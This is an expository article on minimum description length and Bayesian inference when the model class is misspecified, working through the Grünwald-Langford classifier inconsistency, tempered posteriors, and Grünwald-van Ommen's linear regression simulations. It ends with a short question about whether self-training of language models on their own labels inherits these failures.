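# Compression-based learning and self-training when every available hypothesis is wrong

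## Compression, Bayesian inference and wrong model classes

The minimum description length (MDL) principle picks the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises those probabilities as data arrive. The two methods often make the same choice, because every probability corresponds to a code length. The set of hypotheses that a learner can choose from or average over is called its model class. Both methods have good guarantees when the class contains a correct hypothesis. In practice it often doesn't, and then both can settle on a hypothesis much worse than the best one in the class, even with unlimited data. The same problem may affect language models, since some ways of training them without labels also reward compressible answers.

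### Probabilities as code lengths

MDL rests on the idea that any regularity in data can be used to describe them more briefly. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it can be compressed somewhat.

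Suppose ten tosses of a coin come out 0001000010, with 1 for heads. Copying them out takes ten bits. If heads has a chance of 1/5 on each toss, this exact sequence has probability (1/5)² × (4/5)⁸, or about 0.0067. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that number is 7.22, so a code based on this hypothesis can encode the sequence in 7.22 bits, give or take the rounding to a whole number. The same code uses 19.22 bits for a sequence with eight heads and two tails, which is more than the ten bits needed to copy it out.

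Kraft's inequality is the general rule. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can read codewords in a row without separators, their lengths L(x) must satisfy Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1. Only a few codewords can therefore be short, just as only a few outcomes can have high probability. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also gives the converse, that any probability distribution Q defines a code with lengths −log Q(x), which is optimal up to one bit. When Q is a forecast and x is what happened, −log Q(x) is also called log loss, so low log loss is equivalent to a short code.

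A large saving is unlikely to happen by luck. Any one code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair-coin tosses is below one in a million. This holds only for a code chosen before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code that encodes the observed sequence in a single bit.

### Two-part codes and Bayes' rule

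A receiver can't decode the 7.22-bit message without knowing which coin the sender assumed. A two-part code therefore contains a description of the hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits, followed by the data D encoded using H, which takes L(D|H) bits. Two-part MDL picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. An elaborate hypothesis may fit every data point and still be rejected, because describing it takes too many bits.

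A code for hypotheses is also a probability distribution over them, with P(H) = 2^(−L(H)). In Bayesian terms this is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data. Take three possible coins and give the fair one a prior of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The ten tosses then lead to these figures:

| Chance of heads | Prior | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total bits | Posterior |
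|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 0.225 |
| 1/5 | 1/4 | 2 | 7.22 | 9.22 | 0.774 |
| 4/5 | 1/4 | 2 | 19.22 | 21.22 | 0.0002 |

The last column holds the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data. It comes from Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D), where P(D) = Σ P(D|H) P(H).

The denominator P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest product P(D|H) P(H). Minus the logarithm of that product is the two-part code length, L(D|H) + L(H), so two-part MDL, which minimises this length, picks the most probable hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford note in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the two-part code in common use for classifiers is also essentially equivalent to the Bayesian choice. Because of this equivalence, an old worry about priors also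 applies to codes. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another.

P(D) is the Bayesian mixture, the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the data, weighted by the prior. In the example it codes the ten tosses in 8.85 bits, fewer than the best two-part code, because the sum over all the hypotheses is larger than any single term. The mixture can also code the tosses one at a time, predicting each from those before it and then updating the posterior. The three opening tails take 1, 0.76 and 0.62 bits as the evidence for the 1/5 coin builds up, and the head that follows takes 1.72. All ten tosses together take the same 8.85 bits.

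The mixture's code length is at most L(D|H) + L(H) for every hypothesis H in the class. L(H) stays constant as the data grow, so over a long sequence the mixture compresses about as well as any single hypothesis, or better. This argument doesn't require any hypothesis to be correct, so a wrong model class would do little harm if code length were all that mattered.

### When no hypothesis is correct

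A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. According to Grünwald, one attraction of MDL is that it has a clear interpretation whether or not there is a true distribution. That is fair, but having a clear interpretation does not determine how good the chosen hypothesis will be.

To say how wrong a hypothesis is, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true process P* and a hypothesis P it is

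D(P*‖P) = the average, over data x drawn from P*, of log [P*(x) / P(x)].

With base-2 logarithms, this divergence is the expected number of extra bits per observation needed to encode the data using P instead of the true distribution. It is zero only when the two agree. The best available hypothesis, also called the pseudo-truth, is the member of the class with the smallest divergence.

Suppose the real coin lands heads 30% of the time and the class still holds only the three coins in the table. Compared with a code based on the real coin's probabilities, a code based on the 1/5 coin uses an average of 0.041 extra bits per toss, the fair coin 0.119 and the 4/5 coin 0.841. The 1/5 coin is therefore the best available hypothesis, and each toss adds an average of 0.078 bits of evidence for it over the fair coin. After a thousand tosses its expected lead is about 78 bits, or odds of roughly 2⁷⁸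 to 1. The posterior ends up almost certain of a wrong coin, which is the good outcome here because the class contains no better one.

A method is inconsistent when its error stays above the best achievable in its model class however much data it gets, unlike ordinary overfitting, which goes away with more data. The error need not be log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) remark in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal* that the KL-closest hypothesis is often of interest only because it tends to do well by some other measure. In linear regression, for example, it also has the smallest squared error of any hypothesis in the class.

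### The reassuring theorems

The strongest guarantee applies when the correct hypothesis belongs to a countable class, one whose members can be listed. It rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem for two forecasters who watch the same data. If the first gives positive probability to every event that the second does, their forecasts of the entire future eventually agree, with probability 1 under the second's beliefs. This condition holds when the second forecaster's beliefs are the true probabilities and the first uses a Bayesian mixture that gives the correct hypothesis a prior of, say, 1/1000, because the mixture then gives every event at least a thousandth of its true probability. Grünwald and Langford conclude that, in a countable class of classifiers, the posterior probability of the correct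 one tends to 1.

This argument depends on the positive prior probability. In QuantEcon's example, two people have opposite smooth priors over a coin's bias. One expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, while the coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. A smooth prior spreads its probability over a continuum and gives the exact value 0.65 none, so the theorem does not apply. Their forecasts still converge, for reasons special to such simple classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between their forecasts of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses.

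A correct hypothesis withstands even an infinite list of rivals. The ratio P(x)/P*(x) measures how much a single observation favours a rival P over the truth P*. Its average under the truth is Σ P*(x) × P(x)/P*(x) = Σ P(x), which is 1. The expected ratio therefore stays at 1 after any number of observations, and the expected prior-weighted sum of the ratios cannot exceed 1 either, however many rivals there are.

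The calculation changes when the model class is wrong. Suppose the coin again lands heads 30% of the time, and compare the fair coin with the 1/5 coin, the best available. The average ratio is now 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 0.625, or about 1.19. After n tosses the expected ratio is about 1.19ⁿ, although the ratio shrinks on a typical sequence, because the growth comes entirely from rare sequences with unusually many heads. A single rival that fits well only on rare samples does no damage, but an endless supply of rivals can do a great deal if each fits different samples, because some rival will then fit well by chance on nearly every sample. Grünwald and Langford built their example of inconsistency from such a supply.

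Two kinds of wrong class escape the problem under fairly general conditions. Grünwald and Langford describe them as the simple and the convex.

A simple class, such as one with a fixed and finite number of adjustable parameters, has too few really different hypotheses for luck to matter, and with enough data the fit of every hypothesis comes close to its long-run value simultaneously. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the long-run behavior of the posterior without assuming a correct model. Under certain conditions, its probability ends up inside a fixed set of parameter values, but the set may hold more than one point and the posterior need not settle down within it. For example, if the real coin is fair and the class contains only coins with a 1/5 or 4/5 chance of heads, both hypotheses are equally wrong, and each toss multiplies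 or divides the odds between them by four, so the odds never settle.

A class of hypotheses is convex if averaging the probability densities of any hypotheses in it always gives another member of the class. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses the phrase "closed under mixtures" for this property. Averaging densities is different from averaging parameters. The average density of two bell curves centred at −3 and 3 has two humps, so it is not a bell curve. The class of bell curves is therefore not convex, even though it contains the curve centred at 0, the average of the two centres. The class of all mixtures of bell curves is convex.

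Convexity restores the bound on the average ratio. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that in a convex class no rival has an average ratio above 1 against the best available hypothesis. If one did, blending a little of it into the best hypothesis would give a hypothesis closer to the truth. A convex class contains every such blend, so this would contradict the assumption that the original hypothesis was the best. The argument fails for the three-coin class because blending a little of the fair coin into the 1/5 coin gives a coin slightly nearer to 30% heads, but the class does not contain it.

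Their main theorem also covers other classes, under two conditions. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to the best available one, and the class must not be too complex, as measured by how many convex pieces it takes to cover the hypotheses further away. The posterior then concentrates near the best available hypothesis. In a convex class, that hypothesis is unique if it exists, and the complexity condition is easier to check. One application is regression, where a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the curve.

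Ramamoorthi and colleagues give a simpler proof of the central step. If every hypothesis in a convex set is worse than the best available one by at least a fixed margin, and the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the best one, then the posterior probability of the whole set goes to zero. But the bad hypotheses taken together seldom form a convex set, because a mixture of bad hypotheses can be a good one. Ramamoorthi and colleagues also give examples in which the condition on the prior holds and the posterior still fails to concentrate where it should.

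Contrary to common belief, Bayesian inference under a wrong model can fail to find the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen found failures in ordinary linear regression, and they stress that the known theorems for wrong models need substantially stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models.

### An exponent on the evidence

The most widely studied correction changes Bayes' rule by a single number, the learning rate η:

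P_η(H|D) ∝ P(D|H)^η × P(H).

At η = 1 this is standard Bayes. At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so the data have no effect. Values in between give the data less weight, and statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. With η = 1/2 the ten tosses count as five, and the probability of the 1/5 coin falls from 0.77 to 0.56. In terms of code length, the most probable hypothesis minimises L(H) + η L(D|H), so complexity counts more relative to fit when η is below 1.

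This should help because, for any rival further from the truth than the best available hypothesis, raising the ratio to a small enough power brings its average below 1, provided the averages are finite. In the example where the fair coin had an average ratio of 1.19, the average of the ratio raised to the power 0.2 is about 0.998. The exponent makes proofs easier even for correct models. Grünwald and van Ommen cite general consistency theorems for two-part MDL that hold for every η below 1 but need extra assumptions at 1. How small η must be depends on the unknown truth, and Grünwald's SafeBayes procedure is designed to choose it from the data.

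### Models that write their own labels

In self-training, a model answers questions that have no answer key and then learns from its own answers. With no outside check, the trainer often rewards predictability, favouring answers the model gives often, states with confidence or finds likely in view of its other answers. If the model gives an answer probability p, encoding that answer in the model's own code takes −log p bits, so a reward for high probability is a reward for a short description. A labelling assigns one answer to each question in a set. Its code length is the sum of the code lengths of each answer given the earlier ones, and its coherence is minus that sum. True answers may well have short descriptions, because some facts help predict others, but a labelling that calls every statement true may also have a short description.

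In the statistical setting the data are fixed, so a hypothesis that fits them badly has a larger L(D|H). A trainer using self-training also chooses the labels, and can shorten the description by changing them. Does self-training then fail in the same ways as MDL and Bayesian inference when the model class is wrong? And do the corrections for those failures, above all an exponent that gives the data less weight, still work when the model generated the data itself?

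## A classifier that MDL never finds: the Grünwald-Langford theorem

Grünwald and Langford constructed a classification problem in which one classifier has a short description and is better than all the others, yet MDL and Bayesian inference both favor a worse one, no matter how many examples are available. A classifier c assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every input x. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new example.

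### From classifiers to codes

MDL and Bayes' rule both need a probability for the data, and a classifier provides only labels. The usual conversion gives each classifier a noise rate θ and assumes that the true label differs from c(x) with probability θ, whatever the input. If a classifier makes k mistakes on m training examples, the labels then have probability θ^k × (1−θ)^(m−k). This is largest when θ equals the training error k/m, and the labels then take m × H(k/m) bits, where

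H(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log(1−q)

is the binary entropy. H rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1/2, so below that point fewer mistakes mean a shorter code.

Two-part MDL uses nearly the same count. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, and the sender has to communicate the labels. MDL picks the classifier that minimises

log [1/P(c)] + log [number of ways to choose k labels out of m].

The left-hand term is the cost of naming the classifier, and the right-hand term is the cost of pointing out its mistakes.

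After the conversion, when θ matches a classifier's true error rate e, the KL divergence from the truth is H(e) minus a constant shared by all classifiers. The best available hypothesis is therefore the classifier with the lowest error rate, as long as that rate is below 1/2. A learner that converged on this hypothesis would also have found the most accurate classifier.

### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

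Each input in the example is an endless list of binary features x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the classifier c_j simply outputs the feature x_j. The classifier c₀ is good, with error rate μ. All the others are bad, with the same higher error rate μ′. Each example arises in three steps:

1. A fair coin toss sets the label y.
2. With probability 2μ′ the example is hard, and otherwise it is easy. On a hard example every bad classifier guesses by its own fair coin toss. On an easy example every bad classifier is right.
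3. The good classifier errs with probability μ, on hard and easy examples alike.

A bad classifier errs on half of the hard examples and none of the easy ones. Hard examples make up a fraction 2μ′ of the total, so its error rate is ½ × 2μ′ = μ′. If μ = 0.2 and μ′ = 0.3, 60% of the examples are hard. Grünwald and Langford compare the classifiers to stock pickers, and the learner wants the picker who is best on average. In this example, one picker is right four days in five, while the others are always right on easy days and guess by coin toss on hard days.

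The class doesn't contain the true process. Whenever all the bad classifiers agree, the example is easy and their answer is right. A rule that followed them when they agreed, and the good classifier otherwise, would err on only 12% of examples, but no classifier in the class does this. Grünwald and Langford also give a milder variant in which the good classifier never errs on easy examples and errs on a third of the hard ones, so its overall error rate is still 20%. No rule can then do better than the good classifier. The only false assumption left is that the noise is the same for every input, and the same proof still works.

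### Counting the bits

With 1,000 training examples, the good classifier makes about 200 mistakes. Using it to code the labels takes about 1,000 × H(0.2), or 722 bits.

About 600 of the examples are hard. Any particular bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−600), but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and their guesses are independent. Among the first 2^600 on the list, the expected number that get every hard example right is one, and a list a few times longer almost certainly contains one. Specifying a classifier that far down the list takes about 600 bits, and no more bits are needed to correct mistakes. Since 600 is less than 722, MDL picks a bad classifier.

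The number of bits needed to name a classifier depends on the prior. Grünwald and Langford suggest sorting the classifiers into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and giving each of the 2^a members of group a the prior 2^(−a)/(a(a+1)). Naming a member of group 600 then takes 600 + log(600 × 601), or about 618 bits. The table assigns half of the total probability to the good classifier, divides the other half among the bad ones using this prior, and counts mistakes by the MDL formula.

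| Training examples | Hard examples | Total bits, good classifier | Total bits, bad classifier with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 718 | 619 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,214 | 6,026 |

At 100 examples, MDL still selects the good classifier by a narrow margin. After that, each new example adds about 0.72 bits to the good classifier's total but only 0.60 to the best bad classifier's, so the bad classifier overtakes it and the lead keeps growing. At 1,000 examples the bad classifier leads by 99 bits. Chance variation in the sample typically moves the difference by about 30 bits at that size, so it is unlikely to reverse the lead.

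MDL keeps switching to a different classifier. A bad classifier that makes no errors on the first 1,000 examples will get about 30% of the next thousand wrong, but by then another bad one, much further down the list, has made no errors on all 2,000. Each selected classifier also looks more reliable than it is, because its estimated noise rate is zero.

The saving comes from a real regularity, which is that the bad classifiers are always right on 40% of the examples. Luck can't explain all of it, because a code chosen in advance almost never saves hundreds of bits on random labels. The good classifier's code can't exploit the regularity because it applies the same noise rate to every input. MDL finds the regularity but expresses it with a hypothesis that is useless on the hard examples.

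### How large the error can get

The same arithmetic gives the general limit. A bad classifier that fits the training data perfectly needs about 2μ′ bits per example and the good one needs H(μ), so MDL prefers a bad one whenever μ′ is below H(μ)/2. By Theorem 2 of Grünwald and Langford, for every μ between 0 and 1/2, and every μ′ from μ up to but not including H(μ)/2, there is a single learning problem in which the best classifier has error μ but, for all large m, MDL selects one with error μ′ with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−2√m). The same holds for the classifier with the highest posterior probability. The gap between the two errors can be largest at μ = 0.2, where MDL's error can come arbitrarily close to 0.361, a loss of 0.161. When the best classifier is very accurate, the absolute loss is smaller but the ratio of the two errors is larger. With μ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.04,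 four times the best error.

The true worst case is slightly worse. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) proves that MDL's limiting error can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 2^(−H(μ)) but can never exceed it. At μ = 0.2 this is 0.394. A small change to the example leads to the same formula. Suppose each bad classifier errs independently on every example with probability μ′, with no division into hard and easy examples. It classifies all m examples correctly with probability (1−μ′)^m, so naming one that does takes about −log(1−μ′) bits per example. This is less than H(μ) exactly when μ′ is below 1 − 2^(−H(μ)). The upper bound stays below 1/2, so with enough data MDL always does better than a coin toss if some classifier in the class does.

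Full Bayesian classification is harder to analyse because all the classifiers vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the classifiers err independently and each is right more often than not, the vote can be far more accurate than any one of them. In their 2004 version, Grünwald and Langford gave the limit H(μ)/2 for the vote too. Marcus Hutter found an error in the proof, and the journal version proves a smaller gap, with an error up to about 0.259 when μ = 0.2. Grünwald and Langford still suspect that the larger limit is correct.

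In the repaired proof, voting no longer helps. The good classifier now guesses on hard examples, as the bad ones do, and the bad ones all make the same mistake on a few easy examples. Hard examples make up a fraction 2μ of the total. To give the bad classifiers an error of 0.25 against the good one's 0.2, 40% of the examples are hard and the bad classifiers are all wrong on the same one in twelve of the easy examples. With 1,000 examples, it takes about 400 bits to name a bad classifier that guessed every hard label correctly and about 286 to identify its 50 mistakes on easy examples. The total of 686 is again below the good classifier's 722.

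In *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) extended the analysis to continuous priors. They found that the lower bounds on the error also hold for the full posterior, so at μ = 0.2 the error can again approach 0.394. But they measured the error of a classifier drawn at random from the posterior, so the question about the vote remains open.

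Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on the Bayesian learner's error. The learner predicts each label from the examples before it. Whenever its prediction is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding that label took at least one bit. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed the total code length, which is at most the code length using the good classifier plus a term that grows only like log m. Averaged over a long run, the error is at most H(μ). This guarantee is weak. It allows 72% errors at μ = 0.2, and it is below the 50% error rate of a coin toss only when μ is below about 0.11.

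### A rule that finds the good classifier

The training data contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford show this with a rule based on the Occam's Razor bound, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. The rule picks the classifier that minimises

training error + √[ (ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m ].

Here ln(1/P(c)) is the code length of the classifier's name in natural-log units (multiply bits by 0.693).

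The square root in the rule comes from a standard bound. For any one classifier, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to P(c)/m for each classifier c and solving for ε gives the square root. The values P(c)/m add up to at most 1/m over the infinite list, so with probability at least 1 − 1/m, every classifier's score is at least as high as its true error rate.

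On the same 1,000 examples, the good classifier scores 0.2 + 0.062 = 0.262. The bad classifier with the perfect record has a name of 619 bits and scores 0 + 0.467 = 0.467. Bad classifiers with shorter names and a few mistakes also score higher than the good one, because with probability 0.999 no bad classifier scores below its true error of 0.3. As the number of examples grows, the good classifier's score falls towards 0.2 while the bad ones stay at 0.3 or above. Theorem 1 shows more generally that, for every learning problem and every prior that gives each classifier some probability, the rule's error approaches the lowest in the class.

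Both rules penalise long names, but they differ in how long a name a perfect record can justify. A classifier with a true error of 0.2 has a perfect record on 1,000 examples with probability 0.8^1000, or about 2^(−322). Once there are many more than 2^322 candidates, a perfect record is no longer evidence that a classifier is better than the good one. The Occam rule selects a classifier with a perfect record over the good one only if its name takes less than about 188 bits, which is safely below 322. MDL does so for names of up to about 718 bits, which is well above 322.

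Zhu and Srebro describe MDL's mistake as too little regularisation, or too light a penalty on complexity. They multiply the length of the classifier's name by a weight λ, so that λ = 1 is ordinary MDL. In the running example, a weight of about 1.2 would be enough for MDL to choose the good classifier. But for every fixed λ, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 1/λ, there are other problems in which the limiting error stays above the best. To guarantee consistency, λ has to grow with the sample size m, but more slowly than m/log m. A weight proportional to √m works best and is roughly what the Occam rule applies. If λ grows in proportion to m or faster, the penalty can become so heavy that the learner ignores the data and its error approaches 1/2.

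According to Zhu and colleagues, a Bayesian can get the same effect from a prior on the noise rate only if the prior changes with the sample size. Under an assumed noise rate θ, each training mistake adds log[(1−θ)/θ] bits to the codelength. For the length of a classifier's name to count more and more relative to its mistakes as data accumulate, this penalty has to shrink towards zero, so θ has to move towards 1/2. That is a strange belief about noise, so the correction seems hard to justify as a prior that reflects real beliefs.

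### Which priors cause the failure

The construction above depends on being able to name the classifier in position 2^600 with little more than 600 bits. Theorem 2 requires a prior with a heavy tail, under which naming the k-th classifier takes log k bits plus lower-order terms. If it takes d × log k bits instead, Grünwald and Langford's argument works only for errors up to H(μ)/2d. With d = 2, naming the bad classifier in the running example takes 1,200 bits, and MDL no longer selects it. The argument still shows some inconsistency for d = 2, but only if the best classifier's error is below about 0.156. If each classifier has half the prior of the one before, naming number 2^600 takes 2^600 bits and the construction fails altogether.

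So a steeper prior protects against this example, but there are two reasons not to blame the heavy tail. First, when hypotheses have no natural grouping, the code recommended in MDL theory is one whose lengths grow as slowly as possible down the list, which gives a heavy-tailed prior. Second, the prior is crucial here, even with unlimited data, only because the class is wrong; with a correct countable class, the choice of prior makes no difference in the long run.

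The result also holds when the prior correctly gives each classifier's chance of being the best one. Grünwald and Langford draw a classifier according to P(c), give it the good feature, and make all the others bad. Whichever classifier they draw, MDL and Bayesian classification still end up with an error more than 0.05 above that of the Occam rule.

### Is the example too artificial?

Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their learning problem was unnatural, and they agreed that nobody is likely to meet it in practice. But they argued that related failures might occur in more realistic settings, and Grünwald and van Ommen later found such failures in linear regression. Grünwald and Langford left open whether similar examples exist for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks.

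Some of the artificial features aren't necessary. The infinite list of inputs can be replaced by a single real number, with each classifier reading one of its binary digits. The class can also be finite. With n classifiers, the analysis implies that Bayesian inference does worse than the Occam rule while m is below log n. If n is enormous, this could cover every sample anyone will ever collect.

The description language matters more. Zhu and Srebro's limits are worst cases over all priors as well as all learning problems, and a natural description language may do better. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) studied a learner that returns the shortest computer program with no training errors, even when the labels are noisy. This learner gives complexity much less weight than MDL does, and under the worst prior its error could approach 1. When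 complexity is measured by program length, however, its limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(μ)), the same as the limit for ordinary MDL under the worst prior. That is much better than 1, but where an error of 0.2 is achievable, the bound is 0.394, which is still far from consistency.

### An earlier dispute over coding

MDL had already done badly in a classification experiment. In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (1997), Kearns, Mansour and colleagues divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and flipped each training label with a fixed probability. The learner had to work out how many intervals there were. Their version of MDL minimised H(training error) + H(d/m), where d is the number of label switches.

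With 20% noise, MDL at first chose the shortest hypothesis with no training errors, which fit every flipped label as if it were a real interval. At 2,000 examples, that hypothesis had roughly 650 switches instead of the correct 100 or so. At around 2,500 examples, MDL stopped overfitting and its error dropped to match that of the other methods. With 40% noise, it was still overfitting at 15,000 examples.

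Their formulas explain the delay. At 2,000 examples, the noisy hypothesis needs about 0.92 bits per label and the correct one needs 1.01. At 4,000, they need 0.91 and 0.89, so MDL chooses the correct hypothesis. With 40% noise, the same formulas predict the switch at roughly 35,000 examples. A heavier complexity penalty didn't solve the problem, because MDL then used too few intervals on small samples. Cross-validation, which tests each hypothesis on examples held back from training, was not the best method at any sample size but stayed fairly close to the best.

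Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (1999), in *Finding Outpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences*, attributed the problem to an inefficient code and also tested minimum message length (MML), a related method that is both Bayesian and based on compression. According to Grünwald and Langford, the code ignored how precisely to state each parameter, a central concern of MDL. Viswanathan and Wallace later reported a comparison, in *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (2003), in which MML did better than cross-validation and the other methods that Kearns and colleagues had tried.

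None of this solves the Grünwald-Langford problem. In the interval experiment, the class contained the true function and the noise was uniform, so MDL's error would go away with enough data, and a better code could make it go away sooner. In the Grünwald-Langford problem, the error persists however much data there is, and there is no obvious better code. Grünwald and Langford suspect that MML would fail on it too, but they have no proof.

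### Wrong models and larger classes

In theory, Bayes' rule was never meant for wrong models, and a Bayesian can object to the result on those grounds. Grünwald and Langford answer that practitioners apply Bayesian classification to wrong models all the time and can hardly avoid it, since they seldom know how the noise depends on the input. To check whether Bayesians would actually use their conversion, they described the set of classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how they would proceed. All three chose it. Three people is a tiny sample, and Grünwald and Langford admit that the conversion is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs.

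One way to avoid this problem is to enlarge the class until it contains the true distribution. Bayesians who use decision trees often do this by giving each leaf its own noise rate, so that trees of unlimited size can represent any dependence of the noise on the input. The consistency theorems then apply, but the much larger class may need far more data before it predicts well.

Another idea is to make the class convex, since the inconsistency does not arise for convex classes. Grünwald and Langford use three classifiers to show why this may not improve accuracy. Each example falls at random into one of three equally likely situations. In situation j, classifier j is right, and a single fair coin toss decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier therefore errs on a third of the examples.

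The mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence gives each classifier a weight of 1/3 and assumes no noise. Half the time all three classifiers are right, and encoding the label takes 0 bits. The other half, two are wrong, so the true label gets probability 1/3 and takes 1.58 bits. The mixture therefore compresses better than the best single classifier, averaging 0.79 bits per label against 0.92. But whenever two classifiers are wrong, the mixture predicts the wrong label too, so its error rate is 1/2, while each of the original classifiers has an error rate of 1/3. Because the class is convex, a Bayesian learner would converge on this mixture, which has the lowest log loss available, and would predict no better than a coin toss.

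Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent even when the class contains the truth. Their examples need an uncountable class and a prior that gives extremely little probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. Such a prior doesn't compress the data, so their result isn't surprising from the standpoint of MDL. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the class is countable and the best hypothesis can have a prior probability arbitrarily close to 1. Grünwald and Langford's result does require the class to exclude the truth, but for every ε > 0 they can construct a problem in which the best hypothesis is within a KL divergence of ε from the truth and Bayesian inference is still inconsistent.

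## Linear regression with uneven noise: better compression, worse predictions

Bayesian linear regression can fail in much the same way as the classifiers did. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in simulations where the model's only false assumption was that the noise is equally large at every data point.

A linear regression predicts a number Y from predictors X₁, X₂ and so on:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_p X_p + noise.

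The standard model assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance σ² for every input. The learner must learn how many predictors to include, their coefficients β and the variance σ². The part of the model without the noise is the regression function, which gives the average Y for a given X.

### Half the points have no noise

The simulated data had 50 predictors, or 100 in a second version, but only four of them mattered. The true regression function was 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄). In the control experiment the noise had variance 1/40 at every point, as the model assumes.

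In the wrong-model experiment, each data point was one of two types, chosen by a fair coin toss. In one type, all the predictors and Y were exactly zero. The other followed the same regression function as in the control, but with noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance was again 1/40. The points at zero lie exactly on the true regression function and look harmless. Grünwald and van Ommen call them in-liers, the opposite of outliers.

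The learner averaged over 51 models, each using the first k predictors, with k running from 0 to 50. Its prior on k decreased slowly, and its priors on the coefficients and the variance were standard.

This class is misspecified, but its closest hypothesis to the truth in KL divergence has the four real predictors, coefficients of 0.1 and a variance σ² of 1/40. This hypothesis also has the true regression function, so its average squared error is the lowest possible, and its σ² equals that error.

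### What standard Bayes did

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. They measured the squared error on new data, the number of predictors in the most probable model, and overconfidence, which is the actual squared error divided by the squared error the learner expected. This ratio is 1 when the learner estimates its own error correctly.

In the control experiment, standard Bayes did very well on all three measures, and adding another 50 useless predictors made almost no difference. In the wrong-model experiment it did badly on all three, choosing models with too many predictors and being overconfident. With 50 predictors, its squared error was about three times the optimum until it had seen 100 points. Up to then, ignoring the predictors and always guessing zero would have been more accurate, with an error of only 1.8 times the optimum.

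A simpler version of the experiment uses a single input between −1 and 1, with its powers as predictors, and the true regression function is zero everywhere. After 50 points, the most probable model had about 50 terms when it needed none. After 100 points, the fitted curve was still clearly wrong. Standard Bayes fitted the curve very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it on the noisy points alone, so the poor fit came from including the in-liers, even though they all lay on the correct curve.

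Some slowdown is reasonable, because the in-liers carry little information. A good method should need about twice as many points as in the control, and the tempered learners that Grünwald and van Ommen tested needed about that many. Standard Bayes needed far more, and although it eventually recovered, it did so much later with 100 predictors than with 50.

The same thing happened in Bayesian ridge regression, where the learner always uses all 50 predictors and relies on the prior to keep the coefficients small. Grünwald and van Ommen report in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that the estimated coefficients were still wildly wrong at sample sizes below about 300.

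None of this proves inconsistency, since no simulation can run forever or include infinitely many predictors. With a finite number of predictors, a 2013 theorem by De Blasi and Walker implies that the posterior eventually settles near the best hypothesis. The theorem requires that finitely many small neighbourhoods cover the whole class, and Grünwald and van Ommen prove that this condition fails when the number of predictors is unlimited. Together with the later recovery at 100 predictors, this suggests that standard Bayes would never recover in the infinite class. But the condition is only sufficient, so standard Bayes could still recover when it fails. Existing theorems also show that if one of the smaller models is correct, including infinitely many larger ones does no harm.

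### Low log loss without low squared error

These results look impossible at first, because a Bayesian mixture compresses the data about as well as the best hypothesis, or better, even when the class is wrong. Andrew Barron's 1998 version of this guarantee covers continuous parameters. In this regression problem it says that, on average over data sets,

total log loss of Bayes ≤ total log loss of the best hypothesis + (k/2) ln n + a constant.

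Here k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the best hypothesis. That model has five coefficients and a variance, so k is 6. At 100 points the logarithmic term is about 14 nats, or 20 bits, which is only 0.2 bits per point. The amount per point keeps shrinking as the number of points grows.

For any single hypothesis in the class, low log loss also implies low squared error, since

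average log loss = (average squared error) / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²).

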